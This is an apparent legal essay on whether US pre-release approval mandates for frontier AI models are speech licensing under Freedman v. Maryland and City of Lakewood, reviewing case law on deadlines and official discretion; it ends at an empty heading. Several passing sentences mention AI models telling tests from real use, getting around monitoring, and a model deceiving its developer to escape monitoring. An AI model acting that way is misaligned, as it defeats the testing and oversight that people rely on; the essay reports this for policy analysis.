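# Pre-Release AI Testing Mandates as Speech Licensing Under Freedman and Lakewood

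## What is a pre-release testing mandate, and why does the legal test matter?

A pre-release testing mandate is a legal duty to evaluate a frontier AI model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and legislators often define them by the computing power used to train them. A weak mandate requires the developer to test the model and publish some information about the results but lets it decide when to release, while a strong one requires it to wait for an official's approval.

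In the United States, the strong version raises a constitutional question. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges are especially wary of laws that make people get permission before they speak. If releasing a model is speech, or an activity closely tied to speech, then requiring official approval first may be a speech licensing scheme, which needs tight procedures and clear standards. If release is neither, or if the rule burdens speech only as a side effect of regulating something else, the government can defend the rule more easily.

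The question is now a practical one. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government stop releases. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the Trump administration's unpublished review framework as a de facto licensing system.

### What testers look for, and how a model reaches the public

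Testers concentrate on a few capabilities that could do very large harm. In biology, they test whether a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. In cybersecurity, testers measure how well a model finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. Testers also look for precursors to "loss of control", in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. These precursors include the ability to operate autonomously for long periods and to get around monitoring.

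The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, does much of the official testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give evaluators versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see what the underlying model can do.

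The results are far from conclusive. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk. A capability also does not cause harm by itself. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that someone who gets good laboratory advice from a model still has to obtain the biological materials and do the physical experiments. Both points would come up in court, where the government has to show that a restriction does some good.

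A developer can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can host the model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine its outputs. Anyone can then download, change and run the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 this way on July 16, 2026 (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

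After release, a company that hosts a model can still watch for misuse, cut off users, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a copy that someone has downloaded. Websites can take down the files, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. So with open weights, the government's last chance to reliably prevent access is before release. This is the best practical argument for a pre-release rule, but it is awkward constitutionally because First Amendment law disfavors stopping something in advance when it is speech.

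### Five kinds of duty

Laws and proposals differ in how much of the release decision they take from the developer. The five duties below are ordered from least to most official control.

1. Test and publish the results. The developer discloses its methods or findings and keeps the decision to release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The main First Amendment objection to such laws is that they force companies to speak, the problem that Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, take up. Nobody needs permission to release.

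2. Notify the government and wait. The developer files a notice and holds the model back for a set number of days. When the days run out it may release, whether or not an official has responded. Such a duty can harden. The James Madison Institute, a think tank critical of federal pre-vetting, describes how Chinese regulators turned a light registration requirement into a licensing regime by withholding approval until a model satisfied them.

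3. Submit to government testing. Officials, or evaluators they choose, examine the model before the public gets it. CAISI already does this by agreement, and every major American frontier lab takes part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A mandate would make it compulsory. Testing need not come with a veto: under a plan that OpenAI published in 2026 the evaluator cannot block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Helen Toner of Georgetown University prefers early access for regulators to a veto, in a news article that the advocacy group Encode reprinted. Toner's worry is that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which only the company can study an advanced model.

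4. Obtain approval. This is an approval gate, a rule that forbids release until an official or an authorized body has said yes. Its supporters usually point to aircraft certification or drug approval. Anthropic has proposed a regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a model that fails. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting too, but would make any decision to block time-bound and reversible.

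5. Face a stop order after release. An official orders the developer to suspend or withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic's proposal includes this power as well. The frontier laws of California and New York do not: *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that neither lets anyone interrupt a model, even after it has deceived its own developer to escape monitoring. For open weights a stop order could end the developer's own distribution and not much more.

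A single statute can combine several of these. The ranking reflects how much power officials have over the model, which is not quite the same as constitutional risk. An approval gate prevents every developer from releasing a model until an official acts, while a stop order affects only a particular model that an official has picked out, ideally with reasons. A judge could well find the stop order easier to accept, even though it is more drastic.

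### The First Amendment vocabulary

A judge first has to decide whether the law regulates speech or non-expressive conduct, and the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* starts its overview with this question. Ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis and almost always survives. It is unsettled whether AI models count as speech. One essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, treats language models as "pure speech". Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot's outputs are hard to understand as a message from any human to another, though it does not claim that AI has no First Amendment dimension. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way.

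If speech is involved, it matters when the government intervenes. A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops expression before it occurs, rather than punishing it afterwards. An example is a requirement that a censor approve every film before it is shown. Defamation law is not a prior restraint, because the newspaper can print the story and may have to pay damages later. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish classic from administrative prior restraints. A classic prior restraint is an outright ban on publication, like the order the government sought in 1971 to keep the Pentagon Papers out of the *New York Times*. To get one, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing scheme, which can be lawful if it has the right procedural safeguards.

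In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) places approval rules for AI models in the administrative class and expects courts to allow them. The classification is useful, but Mark presents the analysis as a starting point.

A judge also looks at what triggers the restriction. A content-based rule singles out speech by its subject or message. A content-neutral rule does not depend on either. Mark and Scher give the example of public service announcements: a ban on showing cannabis in them is content-based, while a ban on televising any of them after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. The classification usually settles how hard the judge looks at the law:

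- Strict scrutiny, the normal test for content-based rules, upholds a law only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, the normal test for content-neutral rules, upholds a law that serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government often wins.

A test for whether an AI model copies itself to another server looks like a test of conduct, but a test for whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen examines what its text tells a reader. Mark and Scher think this second kind of test creates a real chance that a court would call mandatory tests content-based, and they advise legislators to prepare for either ruling.

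### The burned draft card

The best-known form of intermediate scrutiny comes from a case about burning draft cards. On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, before a crowd that included several FBI agents. Members of the crowd attacked them, and an agent brought O'Brien inside. O'Brien told the agents he was a pacifist and could not kill, according to WashU's case summary, *United States v. O'Brien*. At trial, he told the jury he had burned the card to make other people reconsider the draft.

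Congress had amended the draft law a year earlier to make it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a certificate. A federal appeals court held the amendment unconstitutional: regulations already required men to carry their cards, so in its view the new crime could only be aimed at protest. The Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) reversed that ruling and reinstated the conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren was willing to assume that the burning had a communicative element. But where speech and non-speech are mixed in one act, Warren wrote, the government may regulate the non-speech part, and so limit the speech incidentally, on four conditions:

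1. The regulation is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

The draft-card law met all four requirements. The cards proved that a man had registered, helped him and his draft board reach each other, and reminded him to report a change of address. Burning one frustrated those purposes whether or not he meant it as a protest. Warren contrasted this with a California statute that punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. The harm that statute addressed came from the message itself, so the government could not defend it as a rule about conduct.

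In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court held that what a few members of Congress had said about protesters was not a reason to strike down the law, so a developer would gain little by quoting a hostile senator. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who joined the opinion, left open a possible exception for the rare case in which an "incidental" restriction entirely prevents a speaker from reaching a significant audience. O'Brien himself could have made his point in many other ways, but it is less clear whether a model's developer has any substitute for releasing it.

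The fourth condition is now less strict than its wording suggests. Mark and Scher note that a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive means available, as long as it leaves reasonable alternative ways to communicate.

### One law, two tests: a 60-day review

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring the developer of any new frontier model to submit it to a federal office and wait 60 days before release. The office tests the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control capabilities. It may forbid release if it finds the model "unsafe", and it may extend the review if it needs more time. A developer who disagrees can sue. A small company wants to publish the weights of its new model and challenges the law.

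Under *O'Brien*, the judge weighs the delay against the danger. Congress can regulate a product sold across the country, and preventing a biological attack is plainly an important interest. The company has better arguments on the third and fourth conditions. It can argue that the biological danger arises because a person reads what the model writes and learns from it. That makes the government's interest look less like administering the draft and more like protecting the flag, an interest the Court found was related to suppressing expression. The company can also argue that unreliable tests do not justify a two-month delay in publication. The government will reply that it cares about what the model can do, whatever opinions it expresses, and that nobody can recall published weights. That reply is stronger here than it would be for a hosted model, which the government could order offline later.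 The government would probably win if it had decent evidence of risk.

If the judge treats the law as a license for speech, two precedents govern: *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on the procedures that a film censor must follow, and *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), on how much discretion an official may have over permits for newspaper racks. The judge then examines the law's procedures and standards rather than the size of the danger. An office can refuse a release without a court confirming its decision. The only standard is the word "unsafe", which the office can define for itself. The office must decide within 60 days but can take longer if it wants, so there is no real limit. The company must go to court to challenge a refusal, though *Freedman* puts the burden of suing and proving the case on the censor. The law would probably fail on several of these grounds, and better evidence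 about pathogens would not fix these drafting defects. It could fail in a facial challenge, a lawsuit that attacks a law as written, before the office had reviewed any models.

Congress could fix most of them and still keep the 60-day wait. It could list the capabilities that justify a refusal and let the developer release the model on day 61 unless the office has gone to court, in which case the court would have to rule promptly. The government would still have to justify the restriction itself under whichever level of scrutiny applied. If Congress instead removed the power to refuse and kept only the wait, officials would have no permit to withhold, and the remaining dispute would be whether 60 days is too long.

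The company and the government would therefore first dispute which test applies. Even classifying the law as a licensing scheme may not settle that. Mark and Scher read the cases as exempting a permit rule from *Freedman*'s procedures if it is content-neutral and governs only the time, place and manner of speech.

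## What procedures must a system for licensing speech follow under Freedman?

A government that reviews speech before the public receives it must decide quickly and ensure that a court can rule quickly. It must also go to court itself to justify a refusal, at least when its officials judge the content of the speech. These rules come from Freedman v. Maryland, a prosecution over a film that the state's censors would have approved.

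Maryland made it a crime to show a film without a license from its State Board of Censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the board. In *Freedman v. State*, Maryland's highest court said he had "invited arrest" to test the law, and it upheld his conviction. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the state conceded that the film broke none of its standards and that the board would have licensed it.

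The Court reversed the conviction despite the concession. Under older cases, someone prosecuted for not having a license may challenge the whole licensing system, even if they could have obtained a license by applying. The Court applied that rule to Freedman because the system endangered other films, whether or not his was harmless. An AI developer could use the same rule to challenge a law that licenses speech.

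Freedman argued that Maryland's procedure for reviewing films before they were shown was likely to suppress films that the Constitution protects. He did not argue that all advance review was unconstitutional, because the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961) that an exhibitor has no absolute right to show every film at least once.

The board had no deadline. If it disapproved a film, the exhibitor could ask at least two members to review it again, then appeal to a Baltimore court, and then to the state's highest court. No judge was involved unless the exhibitor sued, and the film could not be shown in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

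### Why the justices distrusted the censor

Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, began by reasoning that a board whose business is to censor may well be less responsive than a court to the interest in free expression. He noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. These reversals show that the board had refused films it should have approved. We can't infer from them how often the board was wrong, because the opinion cites only three cases and exhibitors presumably appealed when they expected to win.

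Delay makes such mistakes worse. If a court ruling takes long enough, the censor's decision is final in practice, even if the statute provides for appeals. An exhibitor who eventually wins may also have missed the best time to show the film.

Brennan was also concerned that Maryland's system required the exhibitor to go to court and persuade a judge that the film was protected, whereas in an obscenity prosecution the state must prove its case. He doubted that many would sue. An exhibitor might have little at stake in any one film, and a distributor could skip Maryland and still show the film in most of the country, since only four states and a handful of cities had active censorship laws. A censor could therefore suppress a protected film without a judge reviewing the decision.

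### The three safeguards

The Court held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films in advance only if its system includes these safeguards:

1. **A short, fixed period of restraint.** Within a brief period that the law specifies, the censor must either issue the license or go to court. Any hold before the final judgment may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound court decision. This stops a censor from suppressing a film by sitting on the application.
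2. **A prompt final decision by a court.** A refusal can discourage an exhibitor even after a temporary hold has run out, because it signals that officials consider the film unprotected. A prompt ruling limits the harm from a mistaken refusal.
3. **The burden on the censor.** The censor must start the court case and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Otherwise a refusal could stand merely because the exhibitor could not afford to fight it.

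Maryland's law provided none of them, and the Court reversed the conviction.

Brennan did not set a number of days, but he cited as a possible model a New York law on obscene books that the Court had upheld in 1957. It provided for a hearing one day after the parties had set out their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing. He also suggested a more relaxed procedure for films, in which a state would let exhibitors submit them early enough for any litigation to finish before opening night, since theaters book films well ahead. An AI law could do the same if developers have a finished model well before they plan to release it.

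Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, would have banned film censorship no matter how quickly the censors acted. The majority still permitted some film censorship. Maryland revised its statute and continued censoring films until 1981, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland*.

### How many days are too many?

Chicago set deadlines for deciding on film permits, but the U.S. Supreme Court found them too long in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968). The police superintendent had three days to have a film inspected and three more to grant or deny a permit. After a denial, the exhibitor had seven days to appeal to a board, which had 15 days to review the film and another 15 to hold a hearing. If the board also refused, it had ten days from the hearing to ask a court for an injunction. The Court counted 50 to 57 days before the case reached a judge, and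 held that this was not the "specified brief period" that *Freedman* required.

Chicago had at least made its board go to court, but it had not assured a prompt decision once the case got there. A local court rule called for a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but no rule set a deadline for the judge's decision. The trial judge was unhappy even with the hearing rule, remarking that "broken heads and fractured legs" mattered far more than "bleeding hearts", and planned to have it changed.

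The U.S. Supreme Court set specific time limits for these safeguards in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). Customs agents had seized the photographs as obscene from Milton Luros's luggage when he returned from Europe. Some or all of them were meant for a hardcover edition of the *Kama Sutra*. The customs statute sent such disputes to court but set no deadlines, so the justices read two into it: the government had to file its case within 14 days of the seizure, and the trial court had to decide within 60 days of the filing. Delays caused by the importer did not count toward these limits.

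The justices took these figures from earlier customs cases. The government and the courts had often met both limits, so the Court saw no undue hardship in requiring them. It also thought a total of 74 days was tolerable for importers, since bringing goods from abroad was already slow. The Court would not accept the longer delays it found in other cases. In some, the government had taken 40 days or six months to file, and some courts had taken three, four or seven months to finish. The Court also warned that the limits may vary with the context and might be different for a film censor, so a legislature cannot assume that 14 and 60 days would be acceptable in a law about AI models.

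The justices could read deadlines into the customs statute because it was federal, but they had no power to reinterpret Maryland's or Chicago's law authoritatively. Black, dissenting, objected that they had written a new censorship law, with a filing deadline that the government had met by one day. Earlier in 1971, in *Blount v. Rizzi*, the Court had refused to save a federal postal law by reading into it a power for officials to seek a court ruling, because that would have meant rewriting the law against the stated wishes of some of its authors. A federal AI law might therefore survive if it merely left out the deadlines, but probably not if it was designed to prevent judicial review.

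These cases had already extended the safeguards from film to customs and the mail, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975) extended them to a city deciding who could use its theaters. On October 29, 1971, a promoter applied to stage the musical *Hair* for six days in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The board in charge had not seen the show or read the script, but it refused because the show would not be "in the best interest of the community". The promoter sued on November 1 and got a hearing three days later, but the trial court did not examine the merits of the refusal until April. An advisory jury and the judge then found the show obscene.

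The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether they were right. The promoter had to bring the lawsuit, carry the burden of persuasion at the first hearing, and wait more than five months while the planned dates passed. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that two lower courts had found that the show violated Tennessee law, and asked whether the city still had to host it. That is a fair complaint about the remedy, but the majority reasoned that the safeguards apply whatever standard the officials use, so even a government with a good reason to refuse has to follow the procedure.

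### Who has to go to court?

The officials in those cases judged particular works, but in 1986 Dallas began to license whole businesses, including adult bookstores, video stores and cinemas, to reduce crime and urban blight. The police chief had to approve a license within 30 days, but only if the health department, the fire department and a building official had approved the premises. None of those three had a deadline, though the city said it gave applicants the inspectors' telephone numbers.

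In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), six U.S. Supreme Court justices found that Dallas could not enforce its licensing requirement against businesses engaged in protected speech. The 30-day deadline did not save the requirement, because inspections could postpone a license indefinitely. The hypothetical 60-day AI review has the same defect because its extensions are open-ended.

The six disagreed about the third safeguard. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens and Anthony Kennedy, required a fixed period and prompt judicial review, but did not require the city to go to court and prove its case. She reasoned that Dallas checked only each applicant's general qualifications, not the content of any book or film, and that an applicant whose whole business depends on a license has every incentive to sue over a refusal, unlike a distributor with one film at stake.

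Brennan, joined by Justices Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, would have kept all three safeguards. Two years earlier, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court had held that North Carolina must either license a professional fundraiser within a brief period or go to court. Those fundraisers also had their livelihoods at stake, and the licensing official was not deciding which speech was protected. Brennan therefore argued that neither of O'Connor's reasons could distinguish the two cases. A wrongful refusal is dangerous because it silences someone, whatever the official's reason for refusing.

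Brennan seems to have had the better argument about *Riley*, but lower courts have generally followed O'Connor because, when no opinion commands a majority, they look for the narrowest one that supports the result. Like O'Connor and the two justices who joined her, the other three justices would not have made Dallas go to court, which made six of the nine. White, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would have required none of the safeguards. He relied on *O'Brien*, compared the ordinance to a rule on parade permits, and noted that Dallas had granted 147 of 165 license requests. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the city could have prohibited these businesses altogether, and so did not need to meet First Amendment standards when it licensed them.

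In 1994, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied O'Connor's two safeguards to ordinances in Amarillo, Texas, that it classed as content-neutral. The Supreme Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), excusing a content-neutral park permit system from *Freedman*'s procedures altogether.

O'Connor's two reasons can conflict when applied to an office that must approve AI models before release. An office that tests each model and refuses some because of what they tell users resembles Maryland's board, which reviewed films one by one, and that would be a reason to make the office go to court. An office that only checked whether a developer had filed a safety plan would be more like Dallas. But a large company that has spent heavily on a model has every reason to fight a refusal, which weighs against giving it the extra protection. A university group that wants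 to publish a model's weights for free may be closer to the film distributor who gives up without suing. *FW/PBS* does not settle what happens when officials judge content and the applicant can easily afford to sue.

### A prompt hearing or a prompt decision?

O'Connor had also left it unclear whether "prompt judicial review" meant only that an applicant must be able to get into court quickly, or that the court must also rule quickly. The Supreme Court took up this question in *City of Littleton, Colorado v. Z. J. Gifts D-4, L. L. C.* (2004).

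Littleton required adult businesses to have a license. City officials typically had about 40 days to make a final decision, and the ordinance listed eight specific circumstances in which they had to refuse a license, according to the summary in Casebriefs' *City Of Littleton, Colorado v. Z.J. Gifts D-4, L.L.C*. A company opened an adult bookstore in a place not zoned for one and challenged the ordinance instead of applying for a license. Rejected applicants could appeal to a state court under Colorado's ordinary rules. The city argued that it had to guarantee only prompt access to a court.

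Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion rejected that argument, and seven justices joined this part of it. A slow ruling can delay a license just as slow access to court can, so the applicant is also entitled to a prompt decision. The city still won because six justices found Colorado's ordinary procedure adequate. Judges there could speed up a case when delay threatened free speech, and the Court saw no reason to doubt that they would. The grounds for refusal, such as the applicant's age or unpaid taxes, were also fairly objective, quick for a court to check, and unrelated to what the store sold.

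MTSU describes the decision as lowering a city's burden. That is right as far as drafting goes, since a city with a law like Littleton's need not include a special deadline for the courts. An AI law could rely on the decision if its grounds for refusal were equally simple. The argument would be much weaker if an official had to decide whether a model's answers made it "unsafe". That is closer to what the film censors did, and in *Teitel* the Court struck down a censorship ordinance because nothing assured a prompt ruling.

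Some of the periods below run until an official acts or files a case, and others run until a court rules. This is one reason they do not set a single limit.

| Case | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Freedman* (1965) | No deadline for the board; in an earlier case, four months to a first court ruling and six to a final one | Rejected |
| *Freedman* (1965), on New York's book law | Hearing after one day, decision within two days of the hearing | Offered as a model |
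| *Teitel* (1968) | 50 to 57 days before the censor went to court | Rejected |
| *Teitel* (1968) | Hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, no assurance of a prompt decision | Rejected |
| *Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) | 14 days to file, then 60 days to a trial court decision | Permitted for customs seizures |
| *Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) | 40 days to six months before filing; three to seven months for the court proceedings | Rejected for customs seizures |
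| *Southeastern Promotions* (1975) | More than five months until a court reviewed the merits | Rejected |
| *FW/PBS* (1990) | 30 days for the license, no deadline for the required inspections | Rejected, because the inspections could delay a license indefinitely |
| *Littleton* (2004) | About 40 days for the city's decision, then court review under ordinary rules | Ordinance upheld; the dispute concerned only the court review |

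## How much discretion may a licensing official have under Lakewood?

Deadlines and court review do little good if an official may refuse a permit for any reason, because the judge then has no standard for reviewing the refusal. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a city may not give an official this power, called unbridled discretion, over an activity closely tied to speech. It also held that someone who needs a permit may challenge the law without first applying.

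### The mayor and the newspaper racks

Lakewood, Ohio, a Cleveland suburb, used to ban all privately owned structures from public property. The Plain Dealer, a Cleveland newspaper, wanted to put coin-operated racks on the sidewalks and sued in January 1983. A federal court found the ban unconstitutional that August, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co*. The city then allowed racks in commercial districts, but only with an annual permit from the mayor.

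Weinstein and Ziegler (1989), in *First Amendment and Land Use*, describe the terms of Lakewood's ordinance. The mayor could grant or deny any application and had to give reasons for a denial, but nothing limited what those reasons could be. An architectural board had to approve the design of each rack, and it had no express standards either. The owner had to cover the city's liability, backed by a $100,000 insurance policy, and accept any other terms the mayor deemed "necessary and reasonable".

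The newspaper never applied. It sued again in April 1984, arguing that the ordinance was invalid however the mayor used it. The trial court upheld the ordinance and a federal appeals court reversed. In June 1988, the Supreme Court held 4-3 that the mayor's power to deny permits and add terms was unconstitutional. Justice Brennan wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Marshall, Blackmun and Scalia. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy did not take part. The Court did not decide whether a city could ban racks altogether or require the insurance.

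### Why the newspaper did not have to apply

Brennan identified two harms that can occur even if the mayor never abuses the power.

One danger of broad discretion is self-censorship. A publisher who needs the mayor's permission may drop a story that criticizes the mayor, which leaves no refusal to challenge in court. MTSU's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* quotes the opinion as calling such self-censorship "immune to an 'as applied' challenge", meaning a challenge to the way an official used a law in a particular case. The annual renewals made this worse, because the mayor would decide on each new permit after a year of reading the newspaper. An AI developer that needed approval for every new model would also keep returning to the same office and have reason to stay on good terms with it.

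The other harm is viewpoint discrimination that a court cannot detect. Suppose the mayor refuses a permit to a hostile newspaper and explains that its racks would clutter the sidewalk. Without a standard for clutter, a judge cannot tell whether that was the real reason, or whether the mayor would have approved a friendlier newspaper's racks. Requiring the mayor to give reasons does not help much if the law accepts any reason.

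Both harms come from the power itself, so officials cannot save a law by showing that they have used that power well. In *Jersey's All-American Bar v. Wash. Liquor Control* (W.D. Wash. 1999), Seattle nightclubs needed permission from the city and the state liquor board to offer music or dancing, but neither the city nor the board had published standards or deadlines. Officials argued that they almost never refused and cared only about safety, and they filed police reports of violence at dance clubs. The judge accepted that the dangers were real but still struck down the permit requirements. Under *Lakewood*, a court may not simply presume that officials will use such a power only for legitimate purposes. If this doctrine applied to an office that reviews AI models, the office could not defend a vague law by pointing out that it had approved every model so far.

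The right to sue without applying goes back to *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938). Griffin, Georgia, prohibited distributing "literature of any kind" without the city manager's permission. Alma Lovell handed out a religious pamphlet and a magazine without asking, because she believed that Jehovah had sent her and that applying would be an act of disobedience. The city court fined her $50, with 50 days in jail if she did not pay. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the ordinance was invalid on its face, so Lovell did not have to seek a permit under it. The city had argued in effect that it regulated only distribution, but the Court answered that publication would be of little value without circulation. A developer could use the Court's reasoning against a law that let it train a model but not release it, if a court accepted the model as something like literature.

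Griffin's ordinance applied to the literature itself, though, while Lakewood's applied to newsracks on city land. The three dissenters in *Lakewood* thought this difference should have decided the case.

### Justice White's objection

Justice White, joined by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, wrote that the majority had taken "an extraordinary doctrine, developed cautiously by this Court over the past fifty years" and applied it where it did not belong. Ordinarily, plaintiffs must show that a law has harmed them. White accepted an exception for laws that require a license for specific conduct that the First Amendment protects, such as handing out leaflets. But he argued that the Constitution does not protect a right to put a newspaper rack on a city sidewalk, and that a city could ban the racks completely because publishers would still have ample other ways to reach readers.

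White concluded that the ordinance regulated where people could place objects on public property, not the circulation of newspapers. In his view, a newspaper that suspected the mayor of censorship should apply for a permit and, if the mayor denied the permit because of what the newspaper had printed, challenge the denial. Until then, he saw no restraint on the press for a court to remedy.

The majority answered that a ban and a discretionary permit are dangerous in different ways. A mayor who chooses which newspapers may put racks on the sidewalk can use that power to punish one for its editorials, which a mayor who must keep every rack off the sidewalk cannot do. This seems right to me as an account of censorship, but it does not fully answer White's objection.

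The outcome still depends on whether a judge describes the activity as placing a box, which sounds like a matter for the public works department, or as circulating a newspaper, which sounds like the work of the press.

Weinstein and Ziegler warned in 1989 that the two absent justices could easily reverse the 4-3 result. But in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), Kennedy, Stevens and O'Connor all joined an opinion that struck down a law partly because it gave an official too much discretion.

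### How definite must a standard be?

*Lakewood* requires a government to make the limits on an official's discretion explicit in the text of the law, in an interpretation that binds the official, or through a well-established practice. A court may not assume limits that the government never adopted.

Licensing standards must be "narrow, objective, and definite", in the usual formula from *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969). The city commission in Birmingham, Alabama, could refuse a march permit if it thought "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. When a representative of the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth asked for a permit, one commissioner told her, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." On Good Friday in 1963, Shuttlesworth helped lead 52 people on a civil rights march without one. They walked two abreast on the sidewalk and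 obeyed the traffic signals, but police arrested them for marching without a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city's list of grounds for refusal left the commissioners to follow their own ideas.

Alabama's highest court tried to rescue the ordinance in 1967 by reading it as an even-handed traffic rule. The justices called this "a remarkable job of plastic surgery" but reversed the conviction because the city had plainly applied the ordinance as written in 1963. They contrasted the case with *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), which upheld a parade law with no written criteria. New Hampshire's highest court had interpreted that law to entitle everyone to a permit, subject only to limits on time, place and manner, and nothing showed that officials had applied it differently. Both results depended on whether anything actually constrained the officials, which is why the Alabama ordinance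 failed despite its long list of criteria.

In *Forsyth County*, the Court looked closely at how the county set permit fees in practice. In January 1987, counterdemonstrators threw rocks at civil rights marchers in the Georgia county, and policing a second march a week later cost more than $670,000. The county then began charging up to $1,000 a day for permits and let its administrator adjust the fee to cover the cost of administration and keeping public order. Two years later, the administrator charged the Nationalist Movement $100 for a rally against the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday, and the group sued instead of paying.

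The administrator testified that the $100 fee reflected a personal judgment of what was reasonable. Bicycle racers had paid $25 and the Girl Scouts $5, and nobody could point to a rule that explained the differences. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5-4 in *Forsyth County, Georgia v. Nationalist Movement* (1992). It did not matter whether the $100 fee was fair, because a facial challenge does not depend on the facts of one permit decision. The ordinance was also content-based, because the administrator had to consider the message and predict how angry it would make people in order to estimate the cost of policing. A lower cap on the fee would not have cured either defect.

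Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that an administrator may not vary fees at will. But he argued that the ordinance used much of the same language as the law in *Cox*, and that a handful of different fees did not prove the administrator had unlimited power. He would have sent the case back for a trial court to find out how the system worked. His objection to deciding on so thin a record is reasonable. A new AI office would have an even thinner record, so a court would have to rely mostly on the statute and any binding rules the office had issued.

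It can be hard to tell whether a permit standard gives officials too much discretion, as a zoning dispute in Hawaii shows. The Spirit of Aloha Temple wanted to hold religious services on farmland in Maui, which required a special permit under five guidelines. One guideline was whether the use would "adversely affect surrounding property". In *Spirit of Aloha Temple v. County of Maui* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this gave officials too much discretion. The county's planning director had testified that the guidelines were "not criteria" and that the commission could refuse a permit based on any one of them. Judge Richard Clifton dissented on this point and would have accepted the guideline.

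Another guideline asked whether the use would unreasonably burden public agencies that provide roads, sewers, schools, police and fire protection. The trial judge had upheld it, and the temple did not appeal that ruling. "Unreasonably" is imprecise, but the guideline lists the services a court should consider. On remand in *Spirit of Aloha Temple et al v. County of Maui et al*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawai‘i removed the invalid guideline and kept the rest, so the commission could still rely on the burden on public agencies. An AI developer might likewise win a facial challenge to one ground for refusal and remain subject to the others.

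Governments can write licensing standards that courts uphold, as Littleton did for adult businesses. Weinstein and Ziegler note that lower courts also upheld newspaper-rack ordinances with neutral criteria.

The 60-day AI review described earlier lets an office refuse any model it finds "unsafe". That standard is close to the one in Birmingham's ordinance, which also mentioned safety and health. Congress could instead allow a refusal only if a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Officials would still have to exercise judgment, but a court would know what evidence to ask for. The office could narrow its discretion further by publishing its tests and passing scores in binding rules. If it could invent a new test after seeing a model, or set a different passing score for each developer, it would regain most of its discretion.

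Mark and Scher suggest that legislators borrow from the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which they call incomplete but ready templates. The suggestion is meant to help a law survive strict scrutiny, but it would also help with *Lakewood*. They are optimistic about approval rules partly because they assume the rules will include clear standards. Drafters will decide whether to include them, but they will also want room to respond to unforeseen dangers.

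### Soda machines and building permits

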